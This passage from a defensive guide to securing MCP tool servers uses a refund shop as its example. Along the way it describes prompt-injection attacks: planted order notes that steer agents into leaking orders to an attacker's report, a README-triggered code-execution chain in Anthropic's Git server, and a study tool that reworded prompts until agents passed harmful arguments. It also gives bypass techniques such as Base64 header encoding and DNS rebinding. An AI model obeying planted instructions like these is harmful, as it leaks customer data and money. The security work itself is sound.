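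AWS can also generate Cedar rules from English sentences, but it warns that the sentences must be precise. This is convenient for a first draft, but given the "$500 or less" example, somebody should read the generated rules. AWS also supports rules that depend on an earlier call, such as one that allows a transfer only to an account the caller looked up within the past hour.

### When the header and the body disagree

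A gateway can apply tool-level rules by reading the `Mcp-Name` header, while the server behind it carries out whatever the body names. Suppose the gateway stops trainees from using `refund_order`, and a trainee's script sends a request that includes these lines:

```http
Mcp-Name: search_orders

{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "refund_order", ... } }
```

The gateway lets the request through because of its header. The server must then compare the two names and reject the call, with status 400 and the error code -32020, `HeaderMismatch`.

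In its July release post, Model Context Protocol wrote that gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly". But in the proposal that introduced the headers, it forbids gateways and servers to trust header values copied from a call's arguments when making security-sensitive decisions, because a model or a malicious client may have chosen them. For example, a customer number in a header needs checking against the authenticated user's permissions. The two positions are compatible if the gateway uses headers only to refuse calls. Its approval of a call is reliable only if the server later confirms that the header was true.

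Older versions of the protocol don't require the comparison, so an attacker might label a request with an old version number and hope that the server still accepts it. Model Context Protocol recommends that a gateway that enforces policy on headers reject requests whose version is missing or too old to require the comparison. A shop that follows this recommendation but still has older clients has to either cut them off or have the gateway read the body.

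Encoding offers another way past a careless gateway. Names with unusual characters travel in Base64, a way of writing any text in plain letters and digits, between the markers `=?base64?` and `?=`. A script could encode an ordinary name too:

```http
Mcp-Name: =?base64?cmVmdW5kX29yZGVy?=
```

This decodes to `refund_order`. A gateway that looks for that literal text won't find it, but the server decodes the header, finds that it matches the body and runs the tool. The specification requires gateways that inspect these values to decode them first. A gateway that allows only the names on a list would be safe here even if its developer forgot to decode them.

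A server can also have clients copy an argument into a header by marking it with `x-mcp-header` in the tool's schema. The Agentic AI Foundation suggests this for values such as region or tenant, which a gateway can use to route or rate-limit calls. It would not work for the shop's refund amounts as they stand, because the schema declares `amount` as a `number` and the specification permits only whole numbers, text and true-or-false values in these headers. A client that finds the marker on `amount` must drop `refund_order` from its tool list. Giving the amount in whole pence would solve this, but the order server would still have to check the refund limit against the amount in the request body.

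### What the result may contain

The server also has to decide which results it may send back. A customer's agent may be allowed to call `search_orders` with the name Smith but not to see most of the Smiths' orders. The server should apply the ownership condition to every row, as in the query for `read_order`. Some databases, including PostgreSQL, can add such a condition to every query automatically, which protects the shop when a developer forgets it. The order server then has to set the customer's identity on the database connection for each request. If it reuses a connection without changing that setting, one customer gets another customer's rows.

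Asana launched its MCP server in May 2025 and discovered on 4 June that a flaw could mix data between customers. Checks on tokens and scopes cannot catch such a fault, because each caller may be a genuine customer making a permitted kind of request. The fault occurs when the server selects which organisation's data to return.

Alexander describes a comparable weakness in MCP's Python SDK. Its session manager looked up a session by ID alone and didn't check that the user making the request had started it, so any logged-in user with a leaked ID could take over the session. The July revision removes sessions, but a server that looks up a shopping basket or a half-finished export by its handle alone has the same weakness.

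An operator can test for this kind of mixing with two invented customers whose orders contain distinctive words. The test calls every tool with each customer's token and searches the results for the other's words. It should send both customers' calls at the same time and leave all caches on, since a fault in shared memory may not appear when the calls arrive one by one.

The server should also remove fields the caller has no use for. A customer's assistant that asks whether a kettle has shipped needs the order's status, but not the staff's comments on the customer. The shop can state the permitted fields in the tool's output schema:

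```json
"outputSchema": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string" },
    "status":   { "type": "string" },
    "total":    { "type": "number" }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "status", "total"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Model Context Protocol requires a server that publishes such a schema to return structured results that conform to it. The last line matters because JSON Schema otherwise accepts extra fields, so a result that included the staff comments would still conform. The server should also send the same data as plain text for older clients. If the developer removes the comments from the structured result but builds the text from the original record, the agent still receives them.

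Removing fields from a tool's response can also protect the server from the agent's next call. If `read_order` returns the customer's checkout note only when a worker needs it, fewer agents will read an instruction planted in the note and act on it.

Size limits reduce the damage when another check fails. The shop might allow `search_orders` to return at most 20 orders and put that limit in the database query, so the server never loads the rest. An agent can repeat the search with different names, so a limit per call slows a leak but doesn't stop it. `export_customers` can't work with such a small limit, which is a good reason to give it its own scope and offer it to very few workers.

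If an export is too large to send in the result, the tool can return a link to a file. The client fetches the file with a separate request, `resources/read`, possibly much later and with a different token. The server has to evaluate all four statements again for that request. If it checks only that the link exists, anyone with a valid token and a copy of the link can download the customer list.

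## Tool arguments as hostile input

A call can pass every check on its token, scopes, object and policy, and still contain an argument that makes the server do something its developer didn't intend. Web developers treat text from a form as hostile because a stranger may type something that a database or command shell interprets as an instruction. Servers should treat arguments written by a model the same way, because a planted order note can influence them even when the call carries a staff member's valid token.

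Some developers seem to trust the model more than they would a stranger. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes servers that skip validation for flexibility or speed and put raw arguments into database queries or functions that run code.

Models sometimes clean up a harmful argument before sending it. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tries to get agents to exploit flawed servers, and reports that agents often escaped odd punctuation or substituted an ordinary file name. In one case, the tool reworded its prompt over seven rounds before the agent passed the argument on intact. A server can't rely on this protection, because anyone with a stolen token can send the same argument from a script.

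### Commands and their options

Suppose the shop adds a `print_label` tool, which prints an address label with a short note for the courier. The order server starts a command-line program to do the printing. Here are two ways to write that step in Python:

```python
# Unsafe: a shell interprets the whole line, including the note
subprocess.run(f'print-label {order_id} "{note}"', shell=True)

# Safer: the program receives the note as a single argument
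subprocess.run(["print-label", "--", order_id, note])
```

In the unsafe version, certain punctuation in the note can end the printing command and start another, which runs with the order server's permissions. This is command injection, which Sun and colleagues found in bytebot, a program that lets agents control a computer. Its file-writing tool put the destination path into a shell command that ran with administrator rights inside a container, and nothing in the tool's description revealed this.

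The safer version doesn't use a shell, but a program may still treat a value that begins with a hyphen as an option, which is called argument injection. The `--` tells many programs that no more options follow. If a program doesn't support it, the server should reject values that begin with a hyphen. Where only a few values make sense, such as the names of the shop's printers, the server should accept only those.

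### File paths

A `read_invoice` tool might take a file name and look for it in the folder `/srv/invoices`. In a path, `..` means the folder above, so `../settings.env` leads out of the invoice folder to a file that could contain the payment key. This is path traversal. The server should work out the final location before it opens anything:

```python
base = Path("/srv/invoices").resolve()
target = (base / filename).resolve()
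if not target.is_relative_to(base):
    raise ValueError("No such invoice")
```

Here `resolve()` removes any `..` and follows symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. Checking only that the path begins with the text `/srv/invoices` would wrongly accept paths in `/srv/invoices-old`. A simpler fix is to accept an order number and look up the file name in the database, so the caller never supplies a path.

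Paths can also come from less obvious inputs. Sun and colleagues describe a server, lanhu-mcp, that extracted a project number from a web address it received and added it to a file path without checking that it was a number. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) found path traversal through pagination cursors, the values that a client sends back to get the next page of a list. A developer might not think to check a cursor, since the server issued it.

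### Database queries

`search_orders` accepts a customer's name. If the server pastes that name into a query's text, a quotation mark in it can end the name early, and the database will treat the rest as SQL, its query language. One search could then return every customer's orders. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the query and its values separately. The ownership check on orders already uses one.

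SQL parameters work for values but not for column names. If the agent can choose how to sort the results, the server should translate words such as "newest" into column names from a fixed list. Parameters also don't escape wildcards, so the server has to. Otherwise, in a query that uses `LIKE` to match part of a name, a search for `%` returns every customer.

Some tools accept a whole query as their argument. The Model Context Protocol specification's page on tools illustrates custom headers with an `execute_sql` tool, whose `query` argument can be any text. Parameters can't help because the caller is supposed to write the SQL. An operator who needs such a tool should give it a separate database account that can read only the data its callers may see. The database will then reject everything else, however the query is worded.

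### Web addresses

Customers often send photos of damaged goods, so the shop might add an `attach_photo` tool that downloads an image from a web address. The order server makes the request from inside the shop's network, which exposes the shop to server-side request forgery (SSRF). An attacker could supply the address of an internal administration site, or 169.254.169.254, where some cloud providers provide each machine with information that can include credentials.

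*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incomplete fix in Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to formatted text. Its tool originally checked only that the caller had supplied a URL. A later version rejected private network addresses, but it checked the host name in the URL before making the request, and a user pointed out that attackers could bypass the check.

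A URL usually contains a name, which the domain name system (DNS) translates into a numerical address. Whoever owns the name controls the translation and can change it between the server's check and its request:

1. The server looks up `photos.example`, gets a public address and approves it.
2. The attacker changes the DNS record to an internal address.
3. The server's download library looks the name up again and connects to the internal address.

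To resist this attack, called DNS rebinding, Syed's draft requires servers to check the resolved address when they connect rather than when they parse the URL. The server can look up the name once, check the address, and connect to that exact address. It should reject private, loopback (the machine itself) and link-local addresses such as 169.254.169.254.

An approved website can also redirect the server to an internal address, so the server should refuse redirects or check each new destination in the same way. FastMCP, a Model Context Protocol library, has a download function that connects to the address it checked. The function also disables redirects, accepts only HTTPS and limits the size and duration of the download.

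Syed also recommends restricting the server's outgoing connections through the operating system or container, which still helps if the check in the code is wrong. If customers upload photos only to the shop's own site, `attach_photo` doesn't need to connect to anything else.

### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Anthropic maintains `mcp-server-git` as a reference for other developers. It lets agents work with Git repositories, which are folders that hold a project's files and their history. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* reports three flaws in it, each listed in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue.

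| Flaw | What the server did | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68145 | It let the operator name one permitted repository, but never compared it with the path in the call | Open any repository on the machine |
| CVE-2025-68143 | Its `git_init` tool created a repository in any folder | Turn a private folder into a repository and read its files |
| CVE-2025-68144 | It passed arguments for `git_diff` and `git_checkout` straight to the Git command | Overwrite a file by supplying an option in place of a branch name |

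An attacker could exploit these flaws through prompt injection, for example by planting instructions in a project's README file. Cyata also found a way to run code if the agent could write files, which Anthropic's filesystem server allowed. Git can run a command from a repository's configuration on each file that someone adds. An agent could create a repository with `git_init`, use the filesystem server to write the attacker's command into the configuration, and then run it by calling `git_add`.

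A tool that writes text files is fairly safe if no program takes commands from those files, and one that adds files to a repository is fairly safe if only trusted people can change the repository's configuration. An agent with both tools can break both assumptions, and neither server has access to the other's calls. Techzine therefore recommends evaluating an agent's permissions as a whole rather than tool by tool.

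The shop could create the same problem with its own servers. Suppose its stock server can write to a shared folder, and the order server loads its settings from that folder. An agent allowed only to update stock files could then change how the order server behaves. The shop can prevent this by running the servers under separate accounts and keeping settings where no tool can write.

Cyata gives this timeline:

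- 24 June 2025: Cyata reports the unchecked paths and the file leak. The next day, the report's status changes to "informative".
- 6 July: Cyata submits a second report, which adds the argument injection and code execution.
- 24 July: Anthropic reopens the report.
- 10 September: The report is accepted.
- 17 December: The flaws receive their CVE numbers, and a fix enters the code.

The process took almost six months. According to The Hacker News (2026), version 2025.9.25 fixed the `git_init` flaw and version 2025.12.18 fixed the other two. Both The Hacker News and Techzine report that the maintainers removed the `git_init` tool completely, but they may differ on when, because Techzine lists the removal among the December patches. Cyata advises users to install version 2025.12.18 or later.

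Removing `git_init` stops agents from creating repositories through this server, but an agent could still change an existing repository's configuration if the filesystem server can write there. Operators who run both servers should block writes to each repository's `.git` folder, where Git keeps that configuration.

*CVE-2025-68144* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the fix for the argument injection. The server rejects values that begin with a hyphen, then uses Git to check that each remaining value refers to something in the repository, such as a branch.

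### Arguments that fit the schema and still do harm

A schema describes the form of an argument. The original schema for `refund_order` accepts any text as an order number and any number as an amount. The shop could tighten it:

```json
"inputSchema": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{5}$" },
    "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 }
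  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The order number must now have exactly five digits, so it can't contain a path or a command. The amount must be positive, and the call can't include extra arguments. Publishing the schema doesn't enforce any of this, so the server has to check each call against it.

Now suppose the agent sends this:

```json
{ "order_id": "10482", "amount": 190.00 }
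```

The arguments satisfy the schema, the amount is below the worker's £200 limit, and the worker may refund any order. But the kettle on order 10482 cost £38.50, so the shop would lose £151.50. Semantic validation catches this by comparing the arguments with the facts. If *a* is the requested refund, *p* the price paid, *r* the total already refunded and *L* the worker's limit, the server should require:

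0 < *a* ≤ min(*L*, *p* − *r*)

For the kettle, the largest permitted refund is min(200, 38.50 − 0) = £38.50, so the server refuses the call. The server must take *p* and *r* from its own records, because an agent could send false values. This check would still allow a full refund for a kettle that isn't broken.

Shi and colleagues propose putting security warnings in tool descriptions, so that the model avoids sending dangerous arguments, and asking the model to reconsider each call. In a test on GPT-4o with 792 malicious prompts, the two measures together reduced the share of cases with at least one successful attack from 63.89% to 0.13%. Without the reconsideration step, accurate warnings reduced it to 9.09% and warnings about the wrong flaw to 12.75%, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from making the model cautious.

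Warnings like these are easy to add, and they can help when an operator can't change a server's code. But they depend on a model reading and following them, and the reconsideration happens in the host, so neither the warnings nor the reconsideration affects a script. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the percentages may not apply to current agents.

### Limits on the schema itself

MCP's definition of an input schema used to specify only `type`, `properties` and `required`, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal to change it. The July 2026 revision allows any JSON Schema 2020-12 keyword, including those for alternatives, conditions and references to other definitions.

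These can make schemas stricter. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a bank transfer tool that accepts either the details for an internal transfer or the details for a wire transfer, but not a mix of both. The shop could do the same for refunds to a card and refunds as store credit.

The new keywords also create risks, so the revision adds rules for references and limits on resources, according to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes. A reference can contain a web address chosen by the schema's author, and if the validator downloads from it, that opens another route to request forgery. The Foundation says implementations must not fetch external references automatically.

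Validation can also take too long. If a schema refers to itself and the validator has to test two alternatives at each level, a short request with an argument nested 30 levels deep could require more than a billion (2³⁰) checks. The Foundation recommends limiting schema depth and validation time.

The order server uses its own schemas, so the main risk is hostile arguments. It should limit the size and nesting of a request before validating it. A gateway that loads schemas from servers the shop bought should treat the schemas as untrusted too.

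### How common the flaws are

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from an August 2026 snapshot of the official MCP registry for 31 patterns associated with eight kinds of weakness. These included command injection and unchecked web requests, but path traversal and database injection had no separate categories.

The scanner flagged 152 servers, or 1.06%, for command injection. Kraishan checked 42 of these findings by hand and judged only seven to be real, a precision of 0.17. Applying that rate to all 152 servers reduces the estimate to about 25, or 0.18%. For unvalidated web requests, Kraishan judged 30 of 42 findings to be real, which reduces the estimate from 1.33% to 0.95%. One person did all the checking, so another reviewer might have reached somewhat different figures.

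Three other studies used different samples and methods:

| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 open-source repositories, published May 2026 | Trace arguments through the code, then attack the server through an agent | 106 previously unknown flaws confirmed |
| Padilla | 414 servers on the public internet, July 2026 | Send test requests to live servers | 68 reportable flaws of all kinds |
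| Shi and colleagues | Public vulnerability reports up to February 2026 | Review each report and its repair | 53 flaws in 45 servers, of which 27 were command injection |

The results can't be combined into one rate. Sun and colleagues counted only command injection, path traversal and request forgery that they could trigger through an agent, so 106 is a minimum. Padilla's 68 flaws include other types, and 49 of the advisories were still confidential when the study appeared, so outsiders could not check them. Padilla also inferred one case of request forgery from a response that took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay suggests the server tried to reach an internal address, but it doesn't show that the server returned any credentials.

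Command injection accounts for half of the 53 flaws that Shi and colleagues collected, and request forgery for only three. In Kraishan's corrected figures, however, unchecked web requests are about five times as common as command injection. Public reports are a poor guide to how common each flaw is, because they depend on what researchers look for and choose to disclose.

Shi and colleagues also found that the average repair changed about 204 lines of code, and that four of the 41 repaired flaws were still exploitable. Operators should therefore retest tools after patching them.

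### Why a scanner's finding is not a confirmed exploit

A scanner that searches for patterns might flag every line in the order server that starts a shell. For one of those lines to be exploitable, several other things must be true:

- a caller can influence the text that reaches the shell;
- no earlier check blocks the harmful value;
- the running server actually offers the tool;
- the command can damage something that matters.

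For instance, the shell command might contain only fixed text, which no argument can change. The pattern alone doesn't show this, which helps explain the low precision of Kraishan's command injection findings.

Scanners that use a language model can perform poorly too. Sun and colleagues compared their tool with two others on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that experts had judged free of them. Cisco's scanner flagged 35 of the flawed servers and 32 of the sound ones, so it barely distinguished the two groups. It mainly checks descriptions and settings, which put it at a disadvantage in a test of flaws inside the code. MCPSafetyScanner flagged 47 flawed servers and 56 sound ones.

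Sun and colleagues' own tool flagged no sound servers and missed ten of the 130 flawed ones (7.7%). But the test was easier for this tool because it had originally discovered 67 of the flawed servers. If all ten misses were among the other 63, as the explanation given for them suggests, the tool missed about 16% of the flaws that other people had found.

An unconfirmed finding can still be a real flaw. Sun and colleagues confirm a flaw only when they can get an agent to trigger it, but an attacker can send the same argument from a script. The shop can test its own findings by sending the suspicious argument directly to a copy of the order server, loaded with invented data, and checking what the server does with it. Some findings aren't worth that effort. If a line passes an argument to a shell, replacing the shell call with an argument list may take less time than proving the line exploitable.

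## Controls that span several calls

The checks described so far examine one call at a time, but some harm results only from several calls together. The agent that tried to get £380 for an espresso machine could do so by requesting £190 twice, because each request would be within the worker's limit. Someone who may read any order can copy the whole customer list one order at a time, without calling `export_customers`. Tools can also be harmful in combination, as with the GitHub tools in the NSA's account, which could read private repositories and write to public ones.

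To stop any of this, the server has to work out which calls belong together.

### What links one call to the next

Protocol sessions were a poor way to link calls even before the July 2026 revision removed them. Alexander reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop clients kept one session from launch until the user quit. If the order server had tracked refund totals by session, a ChatGPT user's total would have restarted at zero on every call.

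The server can instead link calls through information it can check itself:

| Link | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | All of today's refunds by `staff-217` | One worker's agents splitting a large refund | Several accounts acting together |
| Object | All refunds on order 10517 | Two workers refunding the same order | Small refunds spread over many orders |
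| Handle | All steps of one export | A call that skips an earlier step | An agent that starts a new export each time |

The shop needs more than one of these controls. The two £190 refunds add up to the price of the machine, so a check on the order alone would allow them. Only the worker's running total shows that the agent has exceeded the £200 limit.

### Handles that leak or arrive in a planted note

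Model Context Protocol says handles work better than session state hidden in the transport, because the model can see them and pass them between tools. That visibility also lets handles spread, and Alexander expects them to turn up in chat logs, copied text and the prompts one agent writes for another.

A leaked handle gives an outsider a way to reach someone else's work. An attacker can also plant a handle of their own. Suppose customers and workers can both use the order server to collect orders in a report, for example for an expense claim:

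1. An attacker with an ordinary customer account creates a report and receives the handle `rep_5tq9`.
2. The attacker places an order with a note telling support agents to add the ten latest orders to `rep_5tq9`.
3. A worker's agent reads the note and calls `add_to_report` for each of those orders.
4. The attacker opens the report with their own valid token and reads ten strangers' orders.

The worker may read all ten orders, and the report exists. The attack works only if the server doesn't check who owns the report. As with orders, the check belongs in the lookup, on every call that uses the handle:

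```python
report = reports.find(id=report_id, owner=token.subject)
if report is None:
    raise ToolError("Report not found or unavailable")
```

In *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?*, Madabhushi (2026) uses the same design for a shopping cart, with the same error message whether a cart doesn't exist or belongs to someone else. The Model Context Protocol forbids servers that implement authorization from treating possession of a handle as authentication.

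Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, writes that a handle planted or read through prompt injection "is a valid credential". This is true only of servers that don't check who owns the handle, and Kale recommends validating the handle on every request.

The owner check can't help if the worker owns several reports and the agent picks the wrong one. Madabhushi recommends giving each object a readable name and repeating it in the result of every call, so that a mistake is visible before the agent does anything permanent.

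### Unguessable handles and bound handles

A server can protect a handle by making it impossible to guess, by binding it to a principal, or both. Alexander recommends at least 128 random bits if the server has no logins. An attacker trying a billion handles per second would need about 5 × 10²¹ years on average to guess a particular one. Randomness doesn't protect a handle that has leaked.

| Situation | Unguessable but unbound | Bound to a principal |
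|---|---|---|
| An attacker tries to guess the handle | Guessing is impractical | The server refuses even a correct guess |
| The handle leaks to another user | The other user gets in | The server refuses |
| A thief has the handle and the owner's token | The thief gets in | The thief gets in |
| Prompt injection steers the owner's agent | The call succeeds | The call succeeds |
| The server has no logins | This is the only option | There is no principal to bind to |

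The order server has logins, so it should bind its handles. It should also make them random, in case a developer forgets the owner check in a new tool. The server can still let users share a report by keeping a list of the people who may open it, much as Google Docs does for a document whose address many people know.

### Task IDs

A large export, such as the customer list, might take ten minutes, which is too long for one request. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* defines an extension that lets the server reply with a task ID, which the client passes to `tasks/get` to check whether the work is finished. That task ID is a handle to the exported list.

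The extension lets servers use task IDs as bearer tokens, as long as nobody can guess them. Mindgard's *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026) points out that the published text never requires a server to check who is asking. The proposal behind the extension did include that requirement. On a server that follows only the published text, anyone with a task ID could read the result, answer questions meant for the user or cancel the work.

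Mindgard, a security firm, thinks the omission was a mistake. It reported it to the maintainers on 30 July, according to *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* (2026). But there is a reason for caution about a universal rule. According to the proposal, many servers have no way to bind a task to a caller, which leaves the task ID as the only defence. That is true of servers without logins, but a server like the shop's receives a verified user ID with every request, so it should bind each task to that user.

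Other protocols are stricter. Agents use the A2A protocol to pass work to each other, and its version 1.0 requires an authorization check on every task operation, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026).

A server can avoid revealing which task IDs exist by returning the same "not found" error whether a task doesn't exist or belongs to someone else. Mindgard itself recommends this, so it goes too far when it claims that even a careful developer can't avoid revealing them because the extension has no error for someone else's task.

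Task IDs can leak through gateway logs. Over Streamable HTTP, the client must copy the ID into the `Mcp-Name` header so that load balancers can route the request. A gateway that logs this header for every call will collect the ID of every task a client polls.

### Handing unfinished work to the client

Sometimes the server needs an answer from the user before it can finish. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* replaces the old method, in which the server sent its own request to the client while the original call stayed open. Suppose a worker's agent requests a £20 refund on order 10517 because a part of the espresso machine is missing:

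1. SupportDesk calls `refund_order` with the order number and the amount.
2. The order server replies that it needs input. The reply contains a question for the worker, "Which part was missing?", and a string called `requestState`, which holds whatever the server needs to continue.
3. SupportDesk gets the answer and repeats the call with the original arguments, the answer and the unchanged string.
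4. The server checks the string, makes the refund and returns the result.

The server can discard its record of the call between steps two and four, and a different machine can finish it, but the caller holds the server's saved state during that time. Model Context Protocol requires servers to treat the returned string as attacker-controlled input. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a file deletion tool that records its progress as readable text. A client could skip the confirmation by changing the recorded step from one to two, and could replace the list of files with `/etc/passwd`.

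The order server can build a protected string one part at a time. Each part blocks an attack that would otherwise succeed:

1. Principal. The server writes in `staff-217`, from the verified token. Without this, a trainee who copied the string from a log could resume a supervisor's refund after the point where the server checked the supervisor's limit.
2. Tool. The server adds `refund_order`. Without this, an agent could present the string to `export_customers`, which might take it as proof that the worker had answered a question about the export.
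3. Hash of the arguments. The server adds a fingerprint of the order number and the amount. Without this, the agent could get the string for a £20 refund and repeat the call with £190.
4. Expiry. The server adds a time five minutes ahead. Without this, someone could save the string and use it months later, when the worker has changed jobs.
5. Single-use number. The server adds a random number and refuses any string whose number it has already accepted. Without this, an agent could send the same valid retry 19 times and collect the full £380 before the check against the price stopped it.
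6. Authentication code. The server calculates a code from all the other parts and a secret key. Without this, the client could write all the other parts itself.

In Python, the finished string might look like this, with `canonical`, `sha256` and `b64` as small helper functions:

```python
payload = json.dumps({
    "version": 1,
    "step": "asked_which_part",
    "sub": "staff-217",
    "tool": "refund_order",
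    "args": sha256(canonical(arguments)),
    "exp": now + 300,
    "nonce": secrets.token_urlsafe(16),
}).encode()

code = hmac.new(key, payload, hashlib.sha256).digest()
request_state = b64(payload) + "." + b64(code)
```

The last two lines use HMAC, a standard method for creating authentication codes. If the client changes a single character of the payload, the code no longer matches. The `canonical` function puts the arguments in a fixed order before fingerprinting them, because two JSON texts with the same content can otherwise have different fingerprints.

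When the string comes back, the server should verify the code before it interprets anything else. It should then repeat its ordinary checks on the token, scopes, order and policy, since the worker's permissions may have changed. All the machines that might receive the retry need the same key and, during an upgrade, the ability to read strings from the previous version.

Only the single-use number requires the server to keep state between calls. Model Context Protocol warns that the other measures limit replay but don't guarantee single use, so a server that needs this guarantee has to enforce it itself. The order server can store each number in a shared database until the string expires.

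HMAC protects the string from changes but doesn't hide its contents, so staff comments don't belong there unless the server also encrypts it. HMAC also doesn't protect the worker's answer, which travels separately, so a dishonest client can invent one.

### Retries and refunds that must not run twice

Suppose the payment provider makes a £20 refund, but the network fails before the order server's reply reaches SupportDesk. The agent can't tell whether the refund went through, so it tries again. The retry looks like a request for another £20.

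An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Reading an order is idempotent, but issuing a refund isn't unless the server makes it so. The NSA notes that MCP doesn't enforce idempotency and leaves it to the client side, where developers may overlook it. A server that can't trust its callers must therefore enforce idempotency itself.

Akuma (2026), in *Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 servers on AWS*, describes a common solution. The caller sends an idempotency key, a value that stays the same when it retries an operation. The server stores the response under a hash of the owner, the tool and the key, together with a fingerprint of the input:

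- If the key is new, the server runs the operation.
- If the key and the input match an earlier call, the server returns the stored response without running the operation again.
- If the key matches but the input differs, the server refuses with an error.

Akuma's server opens datasets, so it can save the new handle and the stored response in one database transaction. The shop's order server can't do this for a refund because the money moves in the payment provider's system. It should record the refund as pending before it contacts the provider, and include its own key in the request if the provider accepts keys. After a timeout, it should check the refund's status with the provider before it tries again.

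The server also has to keep stored responses for as long as an agent might retry. Akuma's stored responses expire when their handles do, which is after 15 minutes in the example configuration, and he warns that they aren't a permanent business record. If the order server used the same setting, an agent that retried after 20 minutes would trigger a second refund.

An idempotency key prevents accidental repeats, but it does little against an attacker, who can send a new key each time. Even without an attacker, a model might write a new key when it retries, since the key is an ordinary argument. The shop could issue the key itself and tie it to one planned refund, but it would still need to limit the total it pays out.

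### Limits on money and volume

Suppose the shop responds to the split refunds by lowering the limit to £50 per refund. An attacker with a worker's token then requests a £49 refund on each of a thousand different orders. Every call passes because it is under the limit, and the shop loses £49,000.

Now the shop adds a cap of £200 a day for each principal. If *s* is the amount the principal has already refunded today and *a* is the new request, the server requires:

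*s* + *a* ≤ 200

After four refunds, *s* is £196. A fifth would bring it to £245, so the server refuses it, and the remaining 995 calls fail too.

How well the cap works depends on the identity it counts by. A worker's tokens last 15 minutes each, so a client can use 96 of them in a day, and a principal can run many agents at once.

| The server counts by | What the attacker does | Loss in one day |
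|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Sends 1,000 refunds of £49 | £49,000 |
| Token | Refreshes the token every 15 minutes | 96 × £196 = £18,816 |
| Agent | Runs 50 agents | 50 × £196 = £9,800 |
| Principal | Any of the above | £196 |

Counting by principal fails if the attacker controls several accounts. An attacker with twenty stolen staff accounts could pay out £3,920, so the shop also needs to keep a total for the whole company and perhaps one for each card that receives money.

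Timing matters too. If 50 calls arrive together, the server might read a total of £0 for each one and approve them all, which would cost £2,450. The server has to check the total and increase it in one step:

```sql
UPDATE refund_totals
SET total_pence = total_pence + :amount
WHERE principal = :subject
  AND day = :today
  AND total_pence + :amount <= 20000;
```

If the update changes no row, the server refuses the refund. If the provider later rejects the payment, the server can subtract the amount from the running total, but after a timeout it should wait until it knows whether the payment went through. A cap that resets at midnight lets an attacker take £196 just before midnight and another £196 just after. Counting refunds over the previous 24 hours prevents this.

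A £200 cap would be too low for a worker who handles many genuine complaints, so the shop should base the cap on its own refund history.

Limits on data should also apply across calls. If `search_orders` returns at most 20 orders and a gateway allows 60 calls a minute, one agent can still collect 72,000 results in an hour. The order server should therefore count how many different customers' records each principal has received. A gateway that reads only the headers can't apply these limits, because the refund amounts and the results are in the message bodies.

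### Logging calls so that someone can trace them

A log of tool names and times would not show who received the £196. The order server might record each refund like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T10:04:31Z",
  "principal": "staff-217",
  "client_id": "https://supportdesk.example/client.json",
  "agent": "support-agent-3",
  "tool": "refund_order",
  "order_id": "10517",
  "amount_pence": 2000,
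  "decision": "allowed",
  "replayed": false,
  "server_trace": "9f2c41",
  "client_trace": "4bf92f"
}
```

The principal and client ID come from the verified token, as does the agent if the token names one. The last field, the trace identifier, comes from the caller. The July 2026 revision standardises trace identifiers in the request's metadata. These identifiers can link log entries across host, client and server, which is useful for debugging an honest agent. But an attacker can omit them or copy someone else's, so the server should also generate its own.

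The log should also record each refused call and the check it failed. A refused £380 refund followed by two £190 refunds is much more informative than the two £190 refunds alone.

Experts differ on whether to log the arguments. The NSA recommends recording the exact parameters of every call and, where feasible, hashes of the results. Akuma's log leaves out argument values, which keeps private data out. The shop could decide separately for each tool. An investigator needs the order number and amount of a refund, but a full record of `search_orders` would become another copy of customers' names and email addresses. The log should never contain access tokens or `requestState` strings.

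### Detecting unusual patterns

The NSA also advises operators to feed these logs into their security monitoring and look for unexpected tool calls, repeated malformed requests and authorization failures. The NSA gives no figures for how many attacks such monitoring catches or how many false alarms it raises.

False alarms are likely to be the main difficulty, because attacks are rare. Suppose the order server receives 10,000 calls a day and an attacker sends ten of them. A detector that catches 90% of hostile calls and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones would raise nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones. If the server blocked every flagged call, it would mostly block ordinary calls.

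Simple rules based on the shop's own business may work better than a general search for anything unusual. For example, the shop could flag a worker who reads orders in numerical sequence, or a call to `export_customers` soon after the agent has read a customer's note. A flag could lower that worker's limits until somebody has checked the log. These rules take effect only after the first few calls, so they can't replace a cap on the harm those calls can do.

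### Revoking access while a task is running

Suppose the shop discovers that a thief has a worker's token and has asked the order server to refund 60 orders as one long task. Revoking the token affects new requests but doesn't stop the task, which no longer needs the token. Mindgard notes that the Tasks extension doesn't tie a task's lifetime to the credential that started it, and that a task may have no time limit.

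The client can't be relied on to stop the work. Cancellation is a request from the client, and the extension obliges the server only to acknowledge it. The operator therefore needs its own way to stop a task:

1. Block `staff-217` in the order server's own records, which the server checks on every call. This takes effect at once, even if the token has ten minutes left.
2. Revoke the refresh token at the issuer, so that the thief can't get another access token.
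3. Find every task that belongs to `staff-217`, stop it and withhold any finished results.

Once the principal is blocked, the owner checks on handles and `requestState` help the shop, because the server refuses that principal whichever handle or `requestState` value the thief presents.

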